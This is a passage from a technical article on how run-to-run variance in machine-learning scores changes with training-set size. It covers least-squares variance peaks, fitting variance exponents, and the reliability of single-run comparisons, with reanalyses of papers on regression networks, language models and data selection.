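### Why the variance can rise

The power laws apply when there are many more examples than parameters. When there are barely enough examples to determine the parameters, adding data can increase both the average error and its spread.

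The best-understood case is least squares, which fits a linear formula with d parameters. Suppose the true relationship is linear and each answer has noise with standard deviation s. If X is the table of training inputs and Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, the excess squared error, averaged over the noise, is s² times the trace of Σ(XᵀX)⁻¹. For normally distributed inputs with mean zero, the average of (XᵀX)⁻¹ is Σ⁻¹/(n − d − 1), so

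expected excess error = s²d/(n − d − 1)

When n is much larger than d, this is close to s²d/n, but it grows without limit as n falls towards d + 1. Mourtada (2019) showed in *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares* that the expected excess error is at least s²d/(n − d + 1) for every distribution of inputs. At n = d this lower bound is d times the noise variance, so the error there can be large even when the inputs are not normal.

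With fewer examples than parameters, many settings fit the training data perfectly. Gradient descent starting from zero finds the one with the smallest parameters. Nakkiran (2019), in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*, gives its expected excess error for uncorrelated normal inputs as approximately

(1 − n/d)‖β‖² + s²n/(d − n)

where ‖β‖ is the length of the vector of true parameters. The first term falls as the data reveal more of β. The second rises because the model must also fit the noise. When n is much smaller than d, it can do so with small parameters. At n = d only one setting fits the data exactly, and it usually has very large parameters. Nakkiran explains this by considering the last example added. Most of its input vector lies in directions that earlier examples already cover, and only a small component is new. The model has to fit the example's noise through that small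 component, which takes a large coefficient.

Nakkiran illustrates the peak with d = 1,000, ‖β‖ = 1 and s = 0.1. In the bias-variance analysis of this example, "variance" means the variance of the fitted parameters, which raises the *average* error. The variance of the scores from one training set to another is a different quantity, but it has a peak in the same place. For normal inputs and noise, the known moments of (XᵀX)⁻¹ give both the mean and the standard deviation of the excess error:

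| Subset size n | Mean excess error | Standard deviation across training sets |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.51 | 0.022 |
| 900 | 0.19 | 0.019 |
| 990 | 1.11 | 0.59 |
| 1,010 | 1.11 | 0.60 |
| 1,100 | 0.10 | 0.015 |
| 2,000 | 0.010 | 0.0006 |
| 10,000 | 0.0011 | 0.00005 |

Going from 900 to 990 examples multiplies the standard deviation by about 30. Beyond the peak, the spread falls much faster than the power laws predict. The average exponent is about 10.6 between 1,100 and 2,000 examples, and still 3.1 between 2,000 and 10,000. It settles at 2, as the quadratic argument predicts, only when there are many more examples than parameters. A steep measured exponent may therefore mean that the experiment started just past a peak.

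The exponent also depends on which parts of the training data vary. Li, Xie and Wang (2020), in *Provable More Data Hurt in High Dimensional Least Squares Estimator*, studied the spread due to the inputs alone, averaging over the noise in the answers. When d and n are both large and n > d, they found that the error is close to normal. For normal inputs, its variance is about

2c³s⁴/[(1 − c)⁴d²], with c = d/n

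This variance also grows without limit as n approaches d. When n is much larger than d, it is about 2ds⁴/n³, so the exponent is 3. In ordinary training the answers vary too, and their noise adds about 2ds⁴/n². This term is much larger, so the exponent becomes 2. In simulations with c = 2/3 and 1,000 repetitions, the 95% intervals contained the error 93.1% of the time with 100 parameters and 95.2% with 400.

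With more parameters than examples, the direction of β relative to the training inputs adds a larger source of spread, with a standard deviation proportional to 1/√d instead of 1/d. It accounts for most of the 0.022 at n = 500. Li, Li and Wang (2026), in *On Eigenvector Statistics of Large-Dimensional Sample Covariance Matrices with Applications*, proved a normal limit for the part of the error driven by noise when the inputs are correlated. A similar result for the total error would also have to account for the direction of β.

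Other models can have more than one peak, or none. *Triple descent and the two kinds of overfitting* (2020) examines nonlinear models on noisy regression tasks, where the average error can peak twice as examples are added, and treats the two peaks as separate phenomena. Penalizing large parameters counteracts both the extreme coefficients and the peak. Ridge regression adds such a penalty to least squares, and *What causes the test error?* (2020) notes a proof that a well-chosen penalty can eliminate the peak in average error for a linear model.

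### When do the power laws apply?

The derivations above assume independent training examples, a smooth loss and a fixed number of parameters as n grows. They also require θ* to lie inside the range of allowed parameters, not on its boundary, and the loss to curve upwards in every direction around θ*.

If θ* lies on the edge of the allowed range, the estimates may not be normally distributed. Suppose a model estimates a mean that cannot be negative, and the true mean is zero. Half of all training sets have a negative average, which the model rounds up to zero, so half of the estimates are identical, though the variance still falls as 1/n. *Asymptotics of constrained M-estimation under convexity* (Brunel, 2025) shows that with a convex loss, the limiting distribution generally depends on both the loss and the shape of the boundary.

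Even when every assumption holds, the theory does not specify how large n must be for its rate to apply, and the required n can depend on more than the number of parameters. Lerasle and Roche (2026), in *Finite sample behavior of the maximum likelihood estimator in the Poisson model*, studied a standard model for counts with normally distributed inputs. A best-fitting set of parameters exists with high probability once n is larger than a constant times d. But for the excess loss to reach the usual rate of d/n, n must be at least of order e^(‖β‖²) × d. For ‖β‖ = 3, the exponential factor is about 8,100. Training can therefore succeed when n is still too small for the usual rate to apply.

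The variance of fitted parameters can shrink at least as fast as 1/n, where n is the number of training examples, even when the number of parameters grows in proportion to n. *A Central Limit Theorem for Regularized M-Estimators* (Louart, 2026) proves this for any fixed weighted sum of the parameters with weights of bounded size. If the penalty is quadratic and the sum's variance shrinks no faster than 1/n, the sum is also approximately normally distributed. The proof requires a penalty that curves upwards everywhere and a loss whose curvature never falls below a positive constant. The log-loss used in classification fails the second condition because its curvature approaches zero as the predicted probability of the correct class approaches 1.

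Neural networks break more of the assumptions. Zhan and colleagues use networks with two hidden layers of 64 units. With eight inputs, these have about 4,900 parameters, more than twice the number of examples in the largest training subset. Swapping two hidden units leaves a network's predictions unchanged, so the best parameters are not unique. The loss is also often flat in some directions, and training usually stops before it reaches a minimum.

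Large language models may be trained on many more tokens than they have parameters. In the document-selection experiment described earlier, models with 1.34 billion parameters were trained on 70 billion tokens, or about 52 per parameter. But that experiment sampled whole documents, and tokens from the same document are related, so the number of independent examples is much smaller than 70 billion. The other problems remain even with more text.

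The approximations also fail when different runs reach very different solutions. Suppose a share q of runs learn a skill and score Δ points higher than the rest. This split alone contributes q(1 − q)Δ² to the variance. If q rises from 1% to 50% and then to 99% as the subsets grow, the contribution goes from 0.01Δ² to 0.25Δ² and back to 0.01Δ². The variance then peaks at an intermediate subset size, even if the number of examples is far from the number of parameters.

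## How fast does the spread shrink in experiments?

The 2015 experiment allows a first check of these predictions. Kaltenbacher and colleagues report the variance of their 100 scores at each subset size, and conclude that the variance is "inversely proportional to the subset size", which would mean an exponent of 1. Their figures show a slower fall:

| Score | Variance at 1 million lines | At 5 million | At 10 million | Ratio of first to last | Exponent |
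|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec accuracy | 2.62 | 1.04 | 0.61 | 4.3 | 0.63 |
| Perplexity | 213 | 119 | 55 | 3.9 | 0.59 |

With an exponent of 1, ten times as many lines would have cut each variance tenfold. The actual cut was about fourfold.

Chance is unlikely to explain the gap. If scores are normally distributed, the ratio of two sample variances, divided by the ratio of the true variances, follows an *F distribution*. With 100 runs at each size, it lies between 0.673 and 1.486 95% of the time. The true ratio for word2vec therefore has a 95% interval of 4.26/1.486 to 4.26/0.673, or 2.9 to 6.3, which gives an exponent between 0.46 and 0.80. For perplexity, the interval is 2.6 to 5.7 for the ratio and 0.41 to 0.76 for the exponent. Both ratio intervals exclude a tenfold fall by a wide margin. Heavy tails would widen them, but the word2vec interval would reach ten only if the excess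 kurtosis were above 7, and the normality tests would almost certainly have detected that.

The table supports "inversely proportional" only in the loose sense that larger subsets give less variable scores. Taking the phrase literally leads to overconfident forecasts. For example, dividing the word2vec variance at 1 million lines by ten gives a predicted standard deviation of 0.51 percentage points at 10 million lines, but the observed value was 0.78.

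### Why was the fall so slow?

The finite pool cannot explain why the spread shrinks so slowly, because drawing subsets from a finite pool makes it shrink faster. Dividing each variance by its finite-pool factor lowers the exponents slightly, to 0.60 and 0.55.

For word2vec, the seed plausibly sets a floor on the variance. *Word Embeddings* (2020) reports that two models trained with the same settings on the same Wikipedia text, shuffled differently, can get entirely different scores on the analogy questions. If the variance is C/n + W, where W is a constant seed variance, fitting the smallest and largest subsets gives W = 0.39 and predicts a variance of 0.84 at 5 million lines. The observed variance there is 1.04, with a 95% interval of 0.80 to 1.40, so the formula fits. The seed would then account for nearly two thirds of the variance at 10 million lines. Training with several seeds on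 one subset would have tested this directly.

Another possible explanation is the fixed test set, which can lower the exponent for accuracy to ½. The word2vec interval includes ½, so we can't distinguish the test set's effect from a seed floor with only three variances.

A seed floor does not explain the perplexity results, because counting word sequences involves no random choice. A floor would also make the variance level off as subsets grow, but the variance fell faster at larger sizes, with an exponent of 0.36 between 1 and 5 million lines and 1.11 between 5 and 10 million. The formula C/n + W predicts a variance of 73 at 5 million lines, well below the observed 119 and its interval of 92 to 160.

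A more likely reason is that an n-gram model grows with its training text, since every new word sequence adds a count. The theory behind an exponent of 1 assumes a fixed number of parameters, so there is no strong reason to expect that exponent here.

Perplexity is also an awkward scale for measuring how fast the variance shrinks. It is the exponential of the average loss, so its standard deviation is roughly the mean perplexity times the standard deviation of the loss. If the mean fell as the subsets grew, part of the fall in variance came from the lower mean. For example, if the mean perplexity had fallen from 300 to 200 (invented figures), the variance of the loss would have fallen by a factor of only 1.7, an exponent of 0.23.

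### Small regression networks

Zhan and colleagues measured the variance at nine subset sizes from 10 to 2,000, enough to show how it changes with size. They scored models with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which integrates the squared difference between the predicted cumulative distribution and a step function that jumps from 0 to 1 at the true value. Lower scores are better, and for a prediction that puts all its probability on one value, the CRPS equals the absolute error.

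They compared four methods. *MAP* trains one network to output a mean and a variance for each example. A *deep ensemble* combines five such networks. *MC Dropout* keeps dropout on at test time and combines 50 predictions. *Bayes by Backprop* learns a distribution for every weight and combines predictions from 50 random draws of the weights. (They left a fifth method, SWAG, out of the main analysis because it often failed on small subsets.)

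For MC Dropout and Bayes by Backprop, the variance usually fell smoothly. On the datasets other than Protein, the fitted exponents ranged from 1.19 to 2.29 for MC Dropout and from 1.10 to 2.18 for Bayes by Backprop. Most lie between 1 and 2, the two rates that theory predicts for smooth scores. The finite pool contributes little to these exponents, since even the smallest pool, with 3,500 examples, would add only about 0.12.

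MAP and deep ensembles behaved differently on three datasets: Kin8nm (the movements of a robot arm), Tetouan (a city's power consumption) and Seoul Bike (bicycle rentals). On these, the variance rose to a peak and then collapsed. The table shows the means and standard deviations of the CRPS on Kin8nm:

| Subset size | MAP mean | MAP standard deviation | MC Dropout mean | MC Dropout standard deviation |
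|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.69 | 0.07 |
| 50 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 0.62 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| 200 | 0.65 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.02 |
| 500 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.21 | below 0.005 |

MAP's standard deviation rose about sevenfold and its average score got worse when the training subset grew from 50 to 500 examples. The problem disappeared at 1,000 examples. A power law fits MAP's curve very poorly, with an R² of 0.158, compared with 0.969 for MC Dropout on the same data.

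The peak on Kin8nm stayed at 500 examples whether Zhan and colleagues used 20, 30 or 50 runs per size. A companion paper with nearly the same design, *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation*, provides better evidence. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that MAP's standard deviation on Kin8nm rose from 0.044 at 100 examples to 0.186 at 500, the largest size they tried. The rise is therefore repeatable, although it was only about half as high as in the first paper.

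The companion paper also gives variance exponents for an artificial dataset, from 0.49 for MAP to 0.83 for MC Dropout. These appear to be slopes of the standard deviation, which would explain why they are far lower than the exponents above. Fitting a line to the standard deviations in the paper's table gives 0.50 for MAP and 0.78 for MC Dropout. The corresponding variance exponents are twice as large, about 1.0 and 1.6.

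### How wrong can a single run be?

Zhan and colleagues also measured how far a single run tends to be from the average of all 50. At the Kin8nm peak, the typical relative error for MAP was 40.4%, and 14% of single runs came within 10% of the average. On Seoul Bike at 100 examples, they report an error of 93.6%, with 5.9% of runs within 10% of the average.

These figures come from picking one of the 50 scores at random, 50,000 times, and taking the root mean square of its relative distance from the mean. The result is the standard deviation divided by the mean, so the 50,000 draws add no information. The 14% corresponds to seven of the 50 runs and the 5.9% to three.

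This makes it possible to check the errors against the published means and standard deviations. On Kin8nm, 0.34/0.83 is 41%, which matches the reported error. But on Seoul Bike, the table gives MAP a mean of 0.95 and a standard deviation of 0.48 at 100 examples, a relative error of 51%, while the reported error is 93.6%. For the ensemble, the table gives 50% and the reported error is 91.4%. Rounding cannot explain these gaps, and the peak errors on the other datasets match the table. A single run would be unreliable at either error level, but 93.6% should not be quoted without noting the discrepancy.

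The definition also explains one of the paper's main findings. Across methods and subset sizes, the rank correlation between the variance and the relative error was between 0.966 and 0.998 on the five datasets tested. The two rankings could hardly disagree, because the relative error is the square root of the variance, divided by the mean, and the variance differs between conditions far more than the mean does. Zhan and colleagues nevertheless present the variance as a signal of where single runs are unreliable.

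The regression of log error on log variance has the same problem. If the mean were the same in every condition, the slope would be exactly ½. The fitted slope is 0.346 because conditions with a large variance also tend to have a large mean. So the correlation adds no evidence beyond the measured variances.

### What causes the peaks?

Zhan and colleagues suspect the loss function. For a true value y, a predicted mean μ and a predicted variance σ², MAP and the ensembles minimize

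½ ln σ² + (y − μ)²/(2σ²)

The gradient of this loss with respect to μ is −(y − μ)/σ². If a network responds to a bad prediction by raising σ from 1 to 10, this gradient becomes 100 times smaller and the bad prediction can persist. A modified loss, *β-NLL*, reduces this effect. In the version used, the gradient is proportional to 1/σ, so the same change in σ makes it only 10 times smaller.

Switching to β-NLL removed the peaks on all three datasets, so the variance no longer rose with subset size. The R² of the power-law fit rose from 0.158 to 0.950 on Kin8nm, from 0.825 to 0.989 on Tetouan and from 0.530 to 0.976 on Seoul Bike. On Kin8nm, training ten networks and keeping the best on validation data gave an R² of 0.583, and training for four times as long gave 0.511, but neither removed the peak. Bad luck with the initial weights and too little training are therefore not enough to explain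 it.

This is good evidence that the loss function matters, but the proposed mechanism is less certain. In the companion paper, MAP's 90% prediction intervals on Kin8nm contained almost none of the test values at 50 examples and only 20% at 500. Its predicted variances were usually much too small, whereas the mechanism depends on variances that are too large. Both can be true if the variances are inflated in only some runs or for some inputs. The contrast with MC Dropout doesn't confirm the mechanism either. According to the implementation details, every method's network outputs a mean and a variance, so dropout itself may prevent the peaks.

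Zhan and colleagues found no peaks in four classification tasks, where the networks do not predict a variance. This fits their explanation for the peaks, though classification differs from regression in other ways too. They also suggest that a poor match between the amount of data and the complexity of the model, which causes the peaks in least squares, may make intermediate subset sizes unstable.

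Some peaks are a side effect of training in small batches. *LCDB 1.1* (2025), a database of learning curves, includes small neural networks whose average error jumps at particular training sizes. At those sizes, the last batch contained only one or a few examples, which disrupted the fit. Among 72 datasets, 8.3% of the networks' curves had a peak. Rescaling each input feature to a fixed range still left peaks in 6.9%, but standardizing each feature to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 removed them all. By contrast, linear discriminant analysis had peaks on about 37.5% of the datasets with or without rescaling, typically where the number of examples was close to the number of input features.

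A batch problem seems unlikely on Kin8nm, since MAP's spread rose steadily over 100, 200 and 500 examples. One way to check is to test a few sizes close to 500. A peak caused by leftover examples should appear and disappear as the size changes by a few examples, while one caused by the loss function should change gradually.

A single failed run can also create a peak. At 200 examples, Bayes by Backprop on the Protein dataset had a mean CRPS of 2.50 and a standard deviation of 14.09, and Zhan and colleagues report a relative error of about 560%. One run in 50 would be enough to produce these figures. If 49 runs scored about 0.5 and one scored about 100, the mean would be 2.5 and the standard deviation 14.1. Leaving out this size and a smaller spike at 20 examples raises the R² from 0.338 to 0.979 and lowers the exponent from 1.79 to 1.65.

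### Language models

There is much less evidence on language models. In *Is More Data Worth the Cost?*, Wiegand, Hrycej and colleagues (2026) trained a very small model (2.4 million trainable parameters) on subsets of a collection of news articles. They repeated some of the training with five seeds and state that variability across seeds "decreases rapidly with increasing subset size". They use this to justify using a single seed in their main experiments.

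Their table gives little support for that description. These are the standard deviations at five of the ten subset sizes, which are counted in sequences of 1,024 tokens:

| Sequences | Loss | Perplexity | Accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.07 | 4,973 | 0.12 |
| 1,024 | 0.02 | 80 | 0.50 |
| 2,048 | 0.08 | 178 | 1.20 |
| 8,192 | 0.06 | 86 | 0.31 |
| 65,536 | 0.03 | 16 | 0.20 |

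The standard deviation of the loss fell from 0.07 to 0.03 as the training data grew 512-fold, though not steadily. A line fitted to all ten sizes gives a variance exponent of 0.17, with a 95% interval from about −0.08 to 0.42. The interval excludes 1 and ½ but includes 0, which would mean the variance doesn't shrink with size. The spread of accuracy was larger at 65,536 sequences than at 128.

The spread shrank rapidly only for perplexity, mostly because the mean fell too. Mean perplexity fell from 76,320 to 567, so its standard deviation would have fallen 135-fold even if the spread in the loss had not changed. As a percentage of the mean, the standard deviation fell only from 6.5% to 2.8%.

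The measurements also come from models at the very start of training. Wiegand and colleagues took them after one pass through each subset in batches of 16 sequences, so the smallest subset allowed eight training steps and the largest 4,096. After eight steps the average loss was 11.24, worse than the 10.8 a model would get by giving every token the same probability. More data and more training steps both changed the spread, and the experiment cannot separate their effects. The main experiments trained models for 150 passes, and the spread after one pass is a poor guide to the spread after 150.

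In the same experiments, token frequencies in a random subset quickly approached those of the full data as the subset grew. By a standard measure of difference between distributions, subsets of 4,096 sequences or more were almost indistinguishable from the full data. But the standard deviation of the loss stayed between 0.03 and 0.06 for subsets of these sizes, so subsets with similar token frequencies can evidently still produce models with different scores.

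*Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) tests a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, on 30 tasks. It compares three random selections of training examples at each size from 50 to 5,000. The median difference in accuracy between the first selection and each of the others was 2.8 percentage points at 50 examples and about 1 point at 5,000. If these differences reflected the spread of scores, the variance exponent would be between 0.45 and 0.5.

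However, the median difference was already 2.6 points with no fine-tuning, when there were no training examples to vary, so something else in the evaluation must have differed between the runs. Part of the later decline would also have happened even if the models' consistency had not changed. Median accuracy rose from about 70% to 93%, and test-set noise is proportional to √(p(1 − p)), where p is accuracy. This factor falls from 0.46 to 0.26, which alone would reduce a difference of 2.8 points to about 1.6.

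### Few labelled examples

Older research on small labelled datasets mostly found that more examples reduce the spread. *A Survey on Stability of Learning with Limited Labelled Data* (Pecher, Srba and Bielikova, 2024) reviewed 415 papers, of which 161 studied the effects of randomness in detail. It describes the reduction as the most consistent finding, though with diminishing returns. Some papers found no significant improvement, and at least one found that the results became less stable.

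Any power law predicts diminishing returns. If the variance is 100/n, going from 10 to 20 examples lowers it by 5, while going from 100 to 200 lowers it by only 0.5. The survey's finding therefore does not show that the variance stops falling or has a floor. To test for that, one has to check whether each doubling of the subset size still removes the same fraction of the variance.

Small experiments would also produce contradictory results even if every true variance followed the same law. Pecher and colleagues note that many papers choose the number of runs arbitrarily, often three or five. Suppose that doubling the examples halves the true variance, and a researcher trains five models at each size. The sample variance will still rise 26% of the time. If the true variance falls fourfold instead, the sample variance will rise 10% of the time.

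According to the survey, some papers found that one well-chosen example reduced the sensitivity of results as much as 16 random ones. Comparing random subsets of different sizes cannot show this effect, because the average quality of their examples is the same.

### How to fit a variance exponent

The usual method is to fit a straight line to the variances on a log-log plot, after any correction for the finite pool. The exponent a is the slope with its sign reversed.

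The uncertainty of the exponent follows from the number of runs. For normal scores, ln s² has a variance of about 2/(R − 1), whatever the true variance is. With R runs at every size, the standard error of the slope is therefore

SE(a) = √(2/(R − 1)) / √(sum of (ln n − average ln n)² over the subset sizes)

For the 2015 data, the numerator is √(2/99) = 0.142. The logarithms of 1, 5 and 10 are 0, 1.61 and 2.30, and their squared deviations from the average add up to 2.79, so the standard error is 0.142/√2.79 = 0.085. The fitted exponents are 0.62 for word2vec and 0.55 for perplexity, with 95% intervals of 0.45 to 0.79 and 0.38 to 0.71. These results are close to those from the F intervals, which used only the smallest and largest subsets.

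With very few runs, 2/(R − 1) underestimates the variance of ln s². For five runs it gives 0.5, but the variance is 0.645, so the interval for the tiny language model uses 0.645. The average of ln s² is also slightly too low in small samples, but if R is the same at all sizes, this shifts every point equally and doesn't affect the slope.

The same formula gives a test of whether a straight line fits. If the power law holds, the sum of the points' squared distances from the line, divided by 2/(R − 1), follows a chi-square distribution with two fewer degrees of freedom than there are subset sizes. For word2vec the result is 0.2 with one degree of freedom, so the line fits well. For perplexity it is 4.1, just above the 5% threshold of 3.84.

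R² is a poor substitute, because it also depends on how steep the line is. MC Dropout on the Make Regression dataset has a high R² of 0.976, but with an exponent of 2.29, nine subset sizes and 50 runs per size, that R² implies a chi-square value of about 85, when a true power law would give about 7. Unless the scores have very heavy tails, the variance did not follow a single power law.

When the scores are not normal, resampling the runs at each subset size, as for a single standard deviation, and refitting the line each time is safer. The middle 95% of the fitted slopes gives the interval. With additive sampling, where each subset contains the smaller ones, the resampling should draw whole series instead of individual scores. Resampling cannot reveal a rare failure that did not occur in the original runs.

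*Scaling Laws for Classical Machine Learning on Tabular Data* (2026) uses a related approach for average error. Between 11 and 30 people repeated each experiment, and a curve, error = aN^(−b) + c, was fitted to each person's results. The spread of b across people indicates how reproducible the exponent is. For a variance exponent, one could divide 100 runs per size into ten groups of ten and fit each group. The standard deviation of the ten exponents, divided by √10, estimates the standard error of their average. That study forces b to be positive, but it is best not to do this for the variance exponent, because cutting off negative estimates makes the average too high when the true exponent is close to zero.

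Fitting a formula with a floor, C/n^a + W, requires more than three subset sizes, because its three parameters can fit three variances exactly or almost exactly. Even with more sizes, a curve with a low exponent and no floor can look much like one with a higher exponent and a floor. Training models with several seeds on each subset measures W separately and removes most of the ambiguity.

Widening the range of subset sizes reduces the number of runs needed to estimate the exponent precisely. A standard error of 0.1 takes about 76 runs at each of two sizes a factor of 10 apart, but about 20 at each if the sizes are a factor of 100 apart. However, measurements at only two sizes can't show a peak or a floor between them. On Kin8nm, a line through MAP's results at 10 and 1,000 examples would give an exponent of about 0.9, even though the standard deviation at 500 was more than four times its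 value at 10.

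## When is one run per method enough to say which is better?

Researchers often compare two methods by training each one once and calling the higher scorer better. How often this picks the wrong method depends on how much scores vary from run to run and on the true gap, which is the difference between the two methods' mean scores over all possible runs.

Suppose method A's mean score is higher than method B's by g, and both methods' scores are normally distributed with standard deviation s. If the two runs are independent, their variances add, so the difference between the scores is normal with mean g and standard deviation s√2. The runs come out in the wrong order when this difference is negative:

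P(wrong order) = Φ(−g/(s√2))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. If the two methods have different standard deviations, √(s_A² + s_B²) replaces s√2.

| True gap, in standard deviations of a single run | Chance of the wrong order |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 43% |
| 0.5 | 36% |
| 1 | 24% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 3 | 1.7% |
| 4 | 0.2% |

The word2vec results of 2015 give realistic values for s. At 1 million lines, s is 1.62 points. If a rival method had the same s and a mean accuracy one percentage point higher, single runs would put the two methods in the wrong order 33% of the time. The chance falls to 24% at 5 million lines and 18% at 10 million. It stays below 5% only if the true difference in mean accuracy is at least 2.3s, which is 3.8 points at 1 million lines and 1.8 points at 10 million.

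Larger subsets make a single run per method more reliable only if the gap between the methods' average scores shrinks more slowly than the spread across subsets. If the gap and the spread both halved between 1 million and 10 million lines, the chance of ranking the methods in the wrong order would stay at about 33%. More data may not reduce the spread, either. Zhan and colleagues found networks whose scores varied most at 500 examples.

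In practice, only the observed gap is known, not the true one. Using the observed gap in the formula is reasonable if all true gaps were equally plausible beforehand. But most new methods differ little from the old ones, so a large observed lead is often partly luck. For example, suppose true gaps in a field are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1 point, and a new method beats the old one by 2 points in single runs at 5 million lines. The formula gives an 8% chance that the new method is really worse. Taking the typical size of gaps into account raises this chance to 21% and lowers the best estimate of the true gap from 2 points to 0.65.

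### A clear difference and an unclear one

ReScraper is a small language model that turns raw web pages into training text by removing menus and advertisements and then keeping, editing, rewriting or deleting each page. In *ReScraper*, Yu, Yan and colleagues (2026) compared its output with that of UltraX, an earlier cleaning model. They trained a 400-million-parameter language model on each output, using five seeds. They averaged scores over 22 tasks, rescaled so that guessing gives 0 and perfect accuracy gives 1.

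The mean score was 0.154 for ReScraper and 0.142 for UltraX, with standard deviations of 0.0039 and 0.0036. Based on these figures, the chance that one run of each would rank them in the wrong order is about 1%. None of the 25 possible pairs of runs is in the wrong order, since ReScraper's worst run (0.148) beat UltraX's best (0.145). However, standard deviations estimated from five runs are imprecise. If the true values were at the upper end of their joint 95% interval, about 1.9 times as large, the chance would be 11%.

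Other rankings from the same experiments are less certain. Yu and colleagues compared eight collections, mostly with one run each. At 400 million parameters, ReScraper scored 0.1535, and the next-best collection, produced by a set of hand-written filtering rules called FineWeb, scored 0.1465. If that were the true gap and the spread were the same, the order would reverse 9% of the time. The collection after that, from a system called DataOrchestra, scored 0.1461, so its order relative to FineWeb would likewise reverse almost half the time.

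Every run for a given method used the same cleaned text, so the standard deviations across the five seeds also do not include the effect of starting from other web pages or of retraining ReScraper.

Results for the same pair of models can be reliable on one benchmark but not on another. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* tested a short warm-up on artificial data, mainly sequences of interleaved brackets. Across three seeds, the warm-up changed the average over ten tasks by +1.9, +1.9 and +1.7 percentage points, but the BLiMP grammar score by −0.3, +0.1 and +0.9.

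These figures are differences between two models with the same seed, so their standard deviation goes into the formula without the factor √2. For BLiMP, the mean is 0.23 and the standard deviation is 0.61, which gives a 35% chance that the difference from a single pair of runs has the wrong sign. A 95% interval for the mean runs from −1.3 to 1.7, so it isn't clear that the models differ on BLiMP at all. For the ten-task average, the standard deviation is about 0.12. Even if the true standard deviation were six times as large, which is possible with only three seeds, the sign would be wrong less than 1% of the time.

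The average varies less between seeds than many of the benchmarks in it. On RACE, a reading test, the effect also changed sign, from −0.6 to +0.6. On OpenBookQA, a science test, it was +1.9 with one seed and zero with another. A researcher who ran only the first of these seeds could have reported a clear gain in science knowledge.

Scoring a run at a single checkpoint adds more noise. The figures above average six checkpoints from the second half of training. Across 12 combinations of model size and training data, using only the last checkpoint reversed the sign of the BLiMP effect in six cases, but never that of the ten-task average. In one case, the last checkpoint showed a gain of 2.9 points, while the six-checkpoint average showed a loss of 0.3. In a longer run, the model with the warm-up was 10.3 points behind on BLiMP after 42 billion tokens, 1.2 behind after 63 billion and 1.3 ahead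 after 84 billion. Even a large gap doesn't always show which method is better, because scores on some benchmarks occasionally move much further than a normal distribution would suggest.

### Random subsets as a control for data selection

Methods for choosing training examples raise the same problem. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* fine-tuned large models to reason in Greek. In one experiment, it scored 62,562 training examples for signs of real reasoning, such as noticing and correcting a mistake, and kept the 15,607 with the highest scores. A model trained on this quarter of the data scored 69.5%, the same as a model trained on all of it.

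The control model, trained on 15,607 examples drawn at random, scored 69.0%, so almost any quarter of the data might have done as well as the selected subset. Comparing the selected subset with a random one of the same size from the same pool changes only which examples the model sees, whereas comparing it with the full pool changes the number of examples as well as their quality.

The remaining difference of 0.5 points is much smaller than the spread of scores. The study reports it as 0.31 standard deviations, but that figure appears to count only test-set noise. Training one configuration with three seeds gave 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. If the same spread applies here, the difference is about 0.11 standard deviations, and with a true gap of that size, one run per method would rank the two methods wrongly 47% of the time.

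One run on each subset cannot establish the study's conclusion that data selection does nothing. Before the experiment, the researchers predicted that selection would win by more than 2 points. With a standard deviation of 4.4 points, a method with a true advantage of 2 points would lose to a random subset 37% of the time. A 95% interval for the true gap runs from about −12 to +13 points, so the result is compatible with a large benefit or a large loss.

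Several random subsets make a much better control than one because they show the range of scores that random selection produces. If the selection method is no better than chance, the selected subset is equally likely to have any rank among the scores. With R random subsets, it comes first with probability 1/(R + 1), which is 17% for five. Coming first among six is therefore weak evidence that the method works. It takes 19 random subsets to bring the probability down to 5%. This calculation holds even if the scores are not normally distributed.

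*Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2024) compared six selection methods with random selection, repeated five times, on two large collections of instructions and conversations. Some of the methods select for quality and others for variety. Each was used to pick 10,000 examples for fine-tuning two models, Llama3-8B and Qwen2-7B, which makes 24 comparisons with random selection. Across the five random draws, the average of six benchmark scores had a standard deviation of 0.5 to 0.9 points, depending on the model and the collection.

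The selected subset beat all five random subsets in five of the 24 comparisons, and chance alone would produce about four. It scored below all five in ten comparisons, so these methods did worse than random selection more often than chance would explain. One such method, which preferred examples that the model predicted poorly, scored 54.0% with Qwen2-7B on one collection, while the worst random subset scored 57.0%.

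Xia and colleagues also report that no method was significantly better than random selection, with p-values of 0.30 or more. That test is weaker than the ranks because it mixes scores from benchmarks on which the models' accuracy ranges from about 33% to 83%, and so could easily miss a steady gain of one or two points.

Comparison with random subsets can also show that a method works. When Xia and colleagues grouped similar examples and favoured long texts within each group, Llama3-8B scored 56.2% on one collection and 55.5% on the other, while the best random subsets scored 54.0% and 54.4%. Choosing by length gave no advantage with Qwen2-7B. The results show that a few random subsets can explain many apparent gains, but they do not show that selection is useless in general, and the models are now old.

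### The best of many runs

A researcher could also draw 100 random subsets, train on each and keep the one with the highest score. That score will probably be well above the mean even if all the subsets are equally good. If scores are normally distributed, the chance that all R of them lie less than x standard deviations above the mean is Φ(x)^R. With R = 100, the median best score is 2.46 standard deviations above the mean and the average best score is 2.51 above it. For the 5-million-line subsets of 2015, 2.51 standard deviations is about 2.6 percentage points.

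How much of the advantage is real depends on where the spread comes from. Suppose the scores have a variance of 1, of which 0.4 comes from the subset, 0.3 from the seed and 0.3 from test-set noise. On average, the best of 100 runs then has

- a score 2.51 points above the mean on the original test set
- a score 2.51 × 0.7 = 1.76 points above the mean on new test questions
- a score 2.51 × 0.4 = 1.00 point above the mean on new questions after retraining on the same subset with a new seed.

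A model's luck on the original questions doesn't carry over to new ones, and retraining with a new seed removes the luck of the seed, leaving only the effect of the subset. In Jordan's experiment with CIFAR-10 classifiers, about 95% of the variance between runs came from the finite test set, so the best of 100 seeds would score about 0.37 points above average on the original images but only 0.02 points above average on new ones.

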